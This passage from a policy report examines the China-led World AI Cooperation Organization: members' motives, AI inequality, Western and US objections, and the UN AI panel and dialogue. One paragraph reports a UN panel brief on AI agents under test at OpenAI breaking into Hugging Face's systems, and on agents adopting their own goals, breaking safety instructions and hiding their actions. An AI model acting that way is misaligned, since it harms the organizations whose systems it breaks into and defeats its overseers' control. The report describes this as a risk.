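Brazil's public position is the best documented, and it shows more interest in keeping options open than in adopting a Chinese system. In Paris in February 2025, Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira called for an inclusive process with "adequate representation" of developing countries, O Mundo Diplomático reported. The foreign ministry's note on joining WAICO emphasises beneficial, safe, ethical and human-centred AI, as quoted in *Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (Farinelli, 2026).

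According to Xinhua's *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026), Brazil's government does not want to depend on any single technological model, whether Chinese or Western, and will keep talking to every initiative that strengthens its digital sovereignty, meaning the country's control over its own data, infrastructure and technology. The account is credible partly because a Chinese state agency had little reason to invent Brazil's reservations about Chinese technology. Xinhua also interviewed Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at Brazil's Federal University of ABC, who favours a closer alliance with China but thinks Brazil needs its own strategy, infrastructure and control of its data to benefit fully.

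Brazil has practical aims too. In May 2025 it signed a memorandum with China on AI infrastructure, training and applications, according to Brasil de Fato's *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development* (2025). Brasil de Fato also reported that Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil at the WAICO ceremony. Her role suggests an interest in AI for government work. IstoÉ's *Governança IA Brasil* (2026) instead presents the decision as a challenge to Washington and contrasts WAICO with Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. That reading fits poorly with the Brazilian government's statement that it will work with both sides.

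Kazakhstan appears to want standing as well as technology. President Tokayev told the 2026 conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua. He also offered to host a regional office, which would give Kazakhstan a role in running the organization. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reports support for sharing AI fairly among countries, but it combines the speeches of Tokayev, the Cambodian and Thai prime ministers and Guterres into one statement, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them wanted.

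Russia's argument is more openly directed against the West. *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, describes WAICO as a way to prevent a digital divide that the AI race could worsen. Maxim Oreshkin, the Kremlin official at the ceremony, went further, saying that the West, unlike Russia and China, does not share its AI technology, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Ao contrário da Rússia e China, Ocidente não compartilha tecnologias de IA* (2026). That is false as a general claim. Yao and colleagues themselves note that Singapore's national AI programme used Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, before switching to Qwen, from China's Alibaba.

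The evidence for Pakistan and Indonesia is indirect and doesn't show how either government weighed technology against good relations with China. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to sign, which suggests that it saw the agreement partly as economic policy. Pakistan already had an action plan with China that covers AI, cloud computing and big data, and it uses a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, according to Yao and colleagues. It may see WAICO as an extension of that relationship.

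### How unequal AI is

Investment in AI is very unequal. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and less than $5 billion in Britain. Brazil's national AI plan, by comparison, provides for about $4 billion over four years. According to the same index, cited by Yao and colleagues, American institutions produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese institutions 15 and European institutions 3.

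Computing power is also concentrated. In November 2025, 484 of the 500 machines on a public list of the fastest supercomputers were in North America, Europe and Asia. The list is only a rough guide to AI computing power, since companies rarely enter their AI data centres and China has largely stopped submitting new machines. The machines are also spread very unevenly within Asia.

Skills and internet access follow a similar pattern. Yao and colleagues say that about a third of Africa's computer science graduates go to work in developed countries, though they give no source for the figure. Training courses and free models are also of little use to people who are offline, and the paper cites International Telecommunication Union data showing that 27% of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2023, compared with 93% in high-income countries.

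AI services can also cost more to use in languages other than English. Yao and colleagues estimate that only about 1,500 of the world's 7,000 or so languages have enough digital material to train a model. Companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text, and a model trained mostly on English may split a Thai or Amharic sentence into several times as many tokens as its English equivalent. Yao and colleagues blame the main Western services for this, but a Chinese model trained on little Amharic would have the same problem, and newer models split many languages into fewer tokens.

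The gap is much smaller in AI use than in AI production. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14% in the Global South. Cheaper models and better internet access could narrow the gap in use fairly quickly, but they would not turn most countries into producers of leading models.

These figures strongly support the claim that AI is concentrated, but they do not show a simple divide between the West and the Global South. China is one of the two leading producers, and the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to the AI Index figures that Yao and colleagues cite. Johanna Costigan, an editor at Stanford's DigiChina project, argues in the project's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that China's claim to belong to the developing world is increasingly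 strained. Supporters can answer that China's strength makes its offer useful, since a country without advanced AI would have little to share.

Good evidence also supports the claim about exclusion. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI (2024) examined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. The result depends on the choice of initiatives, since including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics would leave almost no country out. Some important founders of WAICO, including Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, were not among the 118 because they had endorsed the G20's AI principles.

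It is harder to show that excluded countries are subject to the clubs' rules, because most of those rules are voluntary. Laws and company decisions affect outsiders most. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, American export controls limit who can buy advanced chips, and AI companies decide where to offer their services. Joining WAICO would not give a state a vote on any of these.

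Supporters reasonably reply that voluntary texts can later shape binding ones. For example, the OECD's definition of an AI system became the basis for the definitions in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. Countries that were absent when the OECD wrote it had no say in a definition that now affects their exporters. An organization that helped such countries develop common positions could give them more influence over future definitions and standards, even if it made no binding rules.

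### Why existing bodies might not be enough

Inequality alone does not show that the world needed another organization. The UN already admits almost every state, and in 2024 its General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had proposed. The UN has since created the scientific panel and the global dialogue that China supported in its 2025 plan.

Yao and colleagues reply that the UN lacks money, acts slowly and depends on cooperation between the great powers. They want the UN to coordinate the work while regional groups and smaller platforms deliver more of the practical help. Some evidence supports this view. In September 2025 the United States, the UN's largest funder, told the Security Council that it rejected centralized global governance of AI. The scientific panel and the dialogue also produce assessments and discussion, which do not give a country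 data centres or trained engineers.

This answer explains why China might want to act outside the UN, but not why it needed to found a permanent organization. China could have paid for a larger programme at a UN agency, and WAICO has yet to announce a budget. Yao and colleagues also complain that developing countries struggle to follow so many separate forums, a problem that one more forum could worsen. WAICO would ease that burden only if it let poorer countries pool their experts or skip other meetings. In 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, said they opposed fragmented and duplicated AI governance.

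Much of China's practical help requires no treaty. Yao and colleagues report that a team in Uganda used Qwen to build Sunflower, a model that covers 31 Ugandan languages. Singapore also uses Qwen, although it belongs to the Western-led network of safety institutes. China was training foreign officials before WAICO existed. A workshop in Shanghai in October 2025 had 38 participants from 21 countries.

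Unlike bilateral aid and free downloads, a permanent organization could combine offers from several suppliers, so that members did not depend on China alone, and let small states negotiate together over what they received. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organizations. She argues that many developing countries cannot afford the leading American models and are wary of institutions they did not help to build. But she will not be convinced that WAICO is gaining traction until a broader range of countries signs up.

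Reliable access would be a more valuable benefit. Schaefer notes that rising training costs and growing risks may push Chinese companies to stop releasing their most capable models openly. In the same collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cites media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some of them. People could keep using models they had already downloaded, but companies could keep new ones closed. A treaty that obliged members to keep sharing would protect a country such as Uganda from losing access to new models, but in the official summaries, WAICO's members promise only to encourage open-source development.

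## The case against it from Western governments and analysts

Western opponents of WAICO object for two reasons, which people often merge because both lead a government to stay out. The first is that AI rules need a shared commitment to human rights, and that an organization without a values test would lend legitimacy to governments that use AI for surveillance and censorship. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan have built much of their AI diplomacy on this idea. The second is that the US government distrusts international AI governance in general and prefers to compete with China by exporting American technology and limiting China's access to advanced chips.

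A government that holds the first position could support a strong global AI treaty if the parties accepted human rights obligations. The current US administration would probably reject that treaty too.

### The argument for shared values

Governments can agree that AI should be "safe" and "fair" but disagree about which uses qualify. One that tracks its critics with facial recognition can call the system safe because it works reliably, and one that makes chatbots refuse political questions can say it is protecting the public. Supporters of a values test think states with independent courts and free media can settle such cases together, because they broadly agree on what people need protection from and outsiders can check what each state does. An organization that admits every state must either keep its terms vague or negotiate their meaning with the governments most likely to abuse the technology.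 Those governments could also present their membership as proof that their use of AI is respectable.

The best evidence that the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan hold this view is their support for GPAI and the Council of Europe's convention. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in June, British technology minister Narayan described Britain and Canada as sharing common values and working together on safe AI. These commitments concern AI in general, and most predate WAICO, so they reflect a principle rather than a considered judgment of the organization.

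The same governments apply the principle selectively. Another minister told the House of Lords that Britain also works through the UN, which has no values test (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is consistent if governments require shared values for writing rules together but not for discussing risks.

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, is harder to reconcile with it. Britain and Japan were among its founders in December 2025. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined at a summit in June 2026. Kazakhstan, which most assessments class as authoritarian, joined too. At the same summit, Japan was one of 35 signatories of a text that its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published as the *Joint Statement on AI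 Opportunity Partnership*. The text lists entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law as the signatories' shared values, and mentions neither democracy nor human rights.

Western governments therefore seem to relax the values test when they need minerals or secure supply chains. This makes it harder for them to criticize WAICO's membership, but it doesn't affect the merits of the argument about vague terms.

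### Why the US government objects

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told delegates in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He had taken the same position at the UN five months earlier. He argued that AI policy must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He also said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and that centralized control in the name of safety could become a tool of tyranny.

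In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration supported cooperation among "likeminded nations" but complained that many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or cultural agendas at odds with American values, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). It also objected that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. European critics share this concern about Chinese companies, but they would respond with stronger common rules.

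The US government is open to some international cooperation on AI. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure. The United States also signed the non-binding declaration of the New Delhi summit alongside China, Iran and Russia, MeriTalk reported. On 2 September innovation ministers from the G20, including China's, agreed a statement on emerging technologies. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents it as the start of an American answer to WAICO. At home the administration prefers voluntary commitments. In late September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a voluntary accord with President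 Trump that includes internal and external reviews, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

None of these arrangements gives an outside body power over American companies, and as far as the official summaries show, WAICO wouldn't either. WAICO promises its members no unnecessary constraints on their AI, which is closer to Kratsios's stated ideal than the EU AI Act is. His objection to centralized control therefore fits WAICO poorly, and the United States more likely opposes it because China leads it.

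The clearest sign of an American response to the July signing is a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post. Under the draft, which is addressed to the signatories of the June statement, membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. The draft doesn't mention China or WAICO, but an unnamed US official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance a competing vision. The State Department declined to comment on leaked documents, and China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of politicizing trade and technology.

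The letter was still unsent on 9 November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026). The letter is good evidence of what some officials want, but the administration has not adopted it as policy.

### American exports and limits on chips

The administration's main alternative to global rules is to sell the American "stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a working AI system. The goal of a July 2025 executive order is worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. On 21 October 2025, the Commerce Department announced the American AI Exports Program to carry out the order, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

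In New Delhi, Kratsios added measures aimed at the countries WAICO hopes to attract. He said developing countries face two extra barriers, a lack of finance and a lack of technical skill. To address the lack of finance, he announced AI programmes at American agencies that lend or give money abroad, and a new World Bank fund. To address the lack of skill, he announced a Tech Prosperity Corps that will send technically skilled volunteers to help foreign public services use AI. A National Champions Initiative will integrate partner countries' companies into the American stack. Kratsios promised buyers that they would own what American companies built for them.

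The policy also aims to limit China. Trump repealed the previous administration's rule restricting AI exports to many friendly countries, including India, but he kept China from buying some of the best American chips. By August 2026 the Commerce Department was examining how Chinese companies gained remote access to such chips, and the Treasury Secretary had threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. Pax Silica serves both aims of the policy by encouraging members to run joint projects and coordinate their export controls.

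### Sovereignty and outside scrutiny

Analysts have made more specific objections to WAICO. Arindrajit Basu, who researches cyberspace at Leiden University, sets out several in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. Basu argues that China treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants international norms to reflect its own authoritarian ones.

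Sovereignty is central to this objection. On 23 July, a week after the signing, China released a position paper on cyber governance for a UN meeting in New York. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) quotes the position paper's principle that countries should "respect each other's digital sovereignty" and choose their own path of technological development. WAICO's members likewise act on "sovereign equality". If a member used AI to monitor an ethnic minority and another member asked about it, the first could cite the organization's own principles to argue that its technology is a domestic matter.

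Sovereignty is also a founding principle of the UN, and small states invoke it against pressure from large ones. Kratsios himself offered partner countries "sovereign policies within your borders", and European governments use "digital sovereignty" to mean control over their own data and infrastructure. Critics can fairly reply that the UN combines sovereignty with human rights treaties and with bodies that question governments about their record, and that nothing similar appears in the official summaries of WAICO.

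It is less clear that WAICO would cause more repression. Basu acknowledges that internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia, mainly for domestic political reasons. He also thinks developing countries are unlikely to adopt China's view wholesale, because a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy has not persuaded them to. He wrote in May that they had not backed China's proposed institutions, but that is out of date now that WAICO has 38 signatures. Still, signing is weak evidence that a country agrees with China about state control, as Brazil's stated wish to avoid dependence on any one model suggests.

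Basu also expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions in UN negotiations, which is close to Guey and colleagues' prediction of a caucus. This worry is easier to test, because voting records would show whether members had begun voting together to remove human rights language from UN texts on AI. If they had, the legitimacy objection would be much stronger.

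### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

*How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, a July 2026 article by Hudson Institute researchers Cronin and Lai, argues that WAICO would help China export its whole AI system. A country might begin with a free model and some training, then add Chinese cloud services, digital identity systems and payment systems. Each addition makes the Chinese system harder to leave, and China could then threaten to withhold updates or support during a political dispute. Basu adds that Huawei already holds critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that wherever people use a Chinese language model, it might censor subjects such as the right to protest.

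Cronin and Lai compare WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, as does Kotasthane (2026) in *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last*. Cronin and Lai first say that the programme created a "debt trap" and that AI could create a "tech trap". By the end of their article, they claim only that the programme created fears of debt dependence, which is a weaker basis for the comparison.

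Some Chinese writers recommend seeking influence this way. The scholar Di Dongsheng has urged China to use open-source technology and low prices to gain commercial and geopolitical influence in third countries, according to a summary in *China's AI Strategy*. Di's advice is not government policy, but it shows that the idea does not come only from Western analysts.

Open models weaken the objection considerably, because a ministry can keep any model it downloads and its engineers can retrain it to answer differently. The Next Web reported that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. Download counts exaggerate use, since automated systems download the same model many times, but they show how far Chinese models had spread without WAICO.

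The trap is more plausible for cloud services and new models, which a supplier can withdraw. Reports in July that Beijing might restrict foreign access to China's best models add to the concern. However, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says the heads of Chinese AI companies told visitors that the government had not pressed them to close their models.

American suppliers create the same risk. A commentary from the Swiss business school IMD warns that Washington could cut off a dependent country's access to models or restrict its data. Participants in the closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize said many signatories of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about this in July, after the US government held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A House of Commons committee warned that Britain, too, may not be able to count on its allies for access to technology, according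 to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*.

Cronin and Lai propose that the United States offer partners everything from chips and energy to regulatory advice. They say the aim is to make partners independent, but a country that accepted the whole offer would face many of the switching costs they describe. Their evidence supports buying from several suppliers and insisting on the right to move data and models, but it does not show that joining WAICO is a mistake, because Indonesia and others became large customers of Chinese technology before the organization existed. WAICO would make dependence worse if it steered members towards Chinese products, and could reduce it if it helped them bargain together.

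### Broad membership and weak rules

Critics also doubt that an organization open to every state can agree on much. The more its members differ, the fewer rules they will all accept, and those with the most to lose from a rule have the strongest reason to weaken it. Some participants in the July discussion called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had so far done more to build AI capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

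They also complained that it had few African participants, which is wrong if they meant the signatories. Ten of the first 29 were African, according to The Next Web, and three more African states signed two weeks later. Their point about commitments is better supported, because the summaries describe no binding limits on AI.

Most Western-led bodies have no binding rules either, and the July participants noted that Pax Silica lacked even a public framework or plan. Selective membership probably makes stricter rules possible, as in the Council of Europe's convention, but it has produced few so far.

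Weak rules matter less if WAICO's main job is to provide training and technology. The UN's consultations before its July dialogue on AI drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. WAICO's priorities therefore match what governments say they want. The same result supports the concern, rarely raised by critics, that an organization run only by governments may neglect risks that worry scientists and civil society more than they worry governments.

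The objections also conflict with each other. If WAICO is mostly symbolic, it will not rewrite international norms or trap dozens of countries. Critics could reconcile the two views by predicting an organization with few rules and many Chinese contracts, but they would then need to show that WAICO itself brings about the contracts. Some Chinese accounts describe a more ambitious organization than the critics do. According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute credits WAICO with coordinating rules on the risks of large models and with a dedicated fund for training and computing power, neither of which appears in the official summaries.

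### Whose interests the Western clubs serve

The same Chinese institute accuses the United States of using small, exclusive groups, including the G7 Hiroshima Process, to preserve its technological dominance. American documents support part of this charge. The executive order on exports sets worldwide adoption of American standards as a goal, and the June statement proposes that its signatories explore jointly exporting "our AI stack". Basu similarly concedes that the United States shaped internet governance both to reflect democratic values and to benefit Western companies.

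The charge of self-interest fits some Western-led bodies much better than others. Pax Silica is a commercial and strategic partnership, so its founders expect to gain from it. The Council of Europe's convention mostly imposes duties on its own parties. European companies may benefit if other countries copy European rules, but a government that only wanted to help its industry would be very unlikely to choose a human rights treaty. The founders' self-interest is also a poor reason to prefer WAICO, because China, its founder and host, is one of the two largest producers of AI.

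### Staying out, observing, joining or making a better offer

Staying out of WAICO is the natural choice for a government that believes in the values test, and no major Western democracy had signed by August. Such a government gives up little while the organization has yet to open. The draft American letter goes much further, because it would press other countries to stay out too. Singapore shows why that is difficult. It helped found Pax Silica and is also considering an invitation to WAICO, according to *MDDI's Response to PQ on Singapore's Position*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The China analyst Rui Ma warned that Washington could lose more than it gained from the letter, since it would make the United States look like the side that controls access while China promotes open technology. It would be especially risky to threaten countries that joined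 WAICO because they wanted more than one supplier.

As an observer, a Western government could follow WAICO's work without endorsing it. It is unclear from the summaries whether WAICO will admit observers, but Guterres attended the signing ceremony without joining, and governments could ask for similar access. They could also ask China to publish the full agreement, which would settle several of the disputes above.

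A 2025 editorial in the journal Nature argued that other countries must engage with China's efforts on AI governance. Countries can engage without joining, but a member could object to a bad standard before others adopted it. Britain, France and Germany used this reasoning in 2015 when, despite American objections, they joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a lender that China had proposed. They joined early enough to help negotiate the bank's charter, whereas WAICO's agreement is already signed. A Western state that joined now would lend the organization its reputation before it knew how much influence it would get in return, so it should at least see the voting rules first.

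Western governments can meet the need that brings countries to WAICO by making them a better offer, whether or not they engage with the organization. Cronin and Lai want a dedicated American fund for AI infrastructure in partner countries, with Southeast Asia as a priority. American funding so far is modest. In July the State Department invited bids for three Pax Silica projects worth between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. That system would help American supply chains more than it would help a health ministry that lacks engineers.

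The Tech Prosperity Corps and the new loans come closer to what WAICO promises, but partners also have to believe the help will last. In early 2026 the Trump administration left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their digital skills, and it has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff. At the UN's July meetings in Geneva, Chinese officials and executives pitched open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries. According to Semafor, their unspoken message was that China was reliable while the United States was withdrawing.

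## The case for the United Nations or a Global South body that no great power leads

Some governments and researchers do not want to choose between a Chinese organization and American technology. Some of them want states to make global rules for AI at the United Nations, where almost every state already has a seat. Others want developing countries to organize among themselves, with neither China nor the United States in charge. Many governments support both ideas. But the UN has little power to act on AI, and developing countries' own bodies are short of money and computing power.

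Interest in the UN route has grown quickly. The General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the 2026 general debate, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

### The Scientific Panel

UN members adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to non-military AI.

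The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the first Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

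The General Assembly appointed the Panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, AP reported. America's allies voted for the Panel, as did China and Russia. The Panel has two American and two Chinese members, so its membership gives little support to the fear of authoritarian control. Ukraine supports the Panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions.

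The Panel may publish one report a year and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It reviews existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to inspect models or demand data from companies. Its reports must be relevant to policy but not prescriptive.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has worked fast within those limits, publishing its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five months after the vote. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Bengio added that science cannot guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

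In September the Panel released its first brief, about how, that summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), attributes the break-in to neglect of basic cybersecurity. It also raises the graver concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The Panel suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, though it does not predict a severe loss of human control.

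Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, is more cautious about the Panel in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026). He compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports take six or seven years. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries, which slows its work but makes the findings harder for them to disown. The AI Panel is faster and more independent, and governments have less stake in its conclusions. The Panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports.

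Oweke is also concerned that four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, and that the governments that created the Panel adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles for its work. The resolution leaves open how the Panel should set its own procedures.

### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The first pair came from El Salvador and Estonia. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of two small states as an attempt to move away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. It also notes that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

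Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on it. In their summary the co-chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity, since access alone is not enough.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
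- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Almost any government could accept these points, and none of them commits a government to anything, because the summary is the co-chairs' own and not a negotiated text. Six months earlier, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed six concrete results for the first two Dialogues, including a common framework for evaluating frontier AI (the most capable systems) and a mechanism to make national regulations work together. The Geneva meeting delivered none of the six as an agreed text, though the second Dialogue is still to come.

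That meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether and how the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the first co-chairs acknowledging that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance.

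The disagreement became public in late November 2026. Russia brought a draft resolution to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every UN member. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development, and addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

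The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft tried to influence the 2027 review before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said of the result that the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictation from certain countries and corporations, according to Vesti.

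The EU and many other American allies opposed the draft but had welcomed the Panel in February, so their votes probably reflect distrust of Russia's text and timing more than opposition to a UN role. Still, UN members had agreed on the two bodies by consensus only fifteen months earlier. The new co-chairs have to find common understandings among governments that could not agree on a resolution about the process.

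### Guterres in Shanghai

Guterres went to Shanghai at China's invitation, to attend the World Artificial Intelligence Conference and witness the WAICO signing. His public speech the next day, at the opening of the conference, suggests that he had gone partly to win support for the UN's own plans.

Guterres (2026) mentioned WAICO only once in *Secretary-General*, in the remark that linked it to Xi's 2023 initiative. He then said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and that "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue". He asked for full support for two UN projects to help developing countries. One is a network of centres for AI training and exchange, and more than twenty countries, including China, had already nominated centres for it. The other is a Global Fund for AI, which still lacked formal recommendations. He praised China's open-source strategy as an enormous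 success, but also called for human rights to be protected and for humans to control every life-and-death decision.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of his private meeting with Wang Yi that day, *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), is warmer. It reports that Guterres spoke highly of the initiative and offered UN support for WAICO "in playing an important role". The account and the speech are compatible, but governments write such accounts to suit themselves, so the speech is better evidence of his position.

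He had already welcomed Xi's Global Governance Initiative, a broader set of proposals for reforming international institutions, in September 2025. His spokesman explained the welcome by stressing the need to safeguard an international system with the UN at its core, according to CGTN's *UN chief welcomes China-proposed Global Governance Initiative* (2025). China's public commitment to a central UN role is valuable to a Secretary-General when the UN's largest funder rejects that role for AI. But his presence also lent prestige to an organization whose rules were not widely available. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor may be more reserved.

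### Whether WAICO supports or drains the UN process

Wang told Guterres that one of WAICO's three main purposes is to help the UN play its primary role in AI. China Daily (2026) reported that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said on 31 July that China would work through the UN on major questions about the future of AI governance. China has also acted on this in small ways, such as by nominating a centre to Guterres's network.

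WAICO and the Dialogue could complement each other if WAICO supplied some of the training and technology that the Dialogue only discusses, and if WAICO's members prepared common positions in Shanghai before meeting in New York.

WAICO could take money and experts from the UN process, which has very little of either. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue from existing resources, and asked governments and donors for voluntary contributions. The UN names four contributors that helped participants from developing countries attend the Geneva meeting: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. Neither China nor the United States is on the list. Zambia abstained on Russia's draft in November, citing the lack of secured funds for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

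The Dialogue in New York in May 2027 is a chance to test China's promise. Flights and hotels for a few hundred delegates would cost China very little. If it pays for officials to attend WAICO meetings in Shanghai but not for the same officials to attend the Dialogue, the claim that WAICO supports the UN will be hard to believe.

So far there is no good evidence that WAICO has taken anything away from the UN process. WAICO had not opened by November, and the UN process was already short of money before the signing. American opposition has probably done more than WAICO to weaken the Panel and the Dialogue.

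### The UN bodies cannot bind anyone

The most obvious objection to the UN route is that neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. The UN says that the Panel has no power to set or enforce standards and that the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum. A company could therefore ignore every finding in the Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident without breaking a UN rule.

Defenders reply that this is deliberate. The United Nations argues that a meeting without negotiations lets every country take part on an equal footing and build the shared understanding that later decisions need. Defenders can point to the IPCC, which also had no power to bind anyone but whose first report in 1990 helped prepare the UN climate convention of 1992.

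The UN can also produce treaties that many members first opposed. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start work on a cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed, with most Western governments opposed. Those governments then joined the negotiations, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote. The parallel with November's 79 votes on AI is inexact, because the Russian AI draft was about the existing UN process and not a new treaty. But the cybercrime treaty shows that a divided vote on a Russian text does not rule out later agreement. Agreement can also have drawbacks. Human rights groups complain that the cybercrime treaty gives governments wide surveillance powers with weak safeguards.

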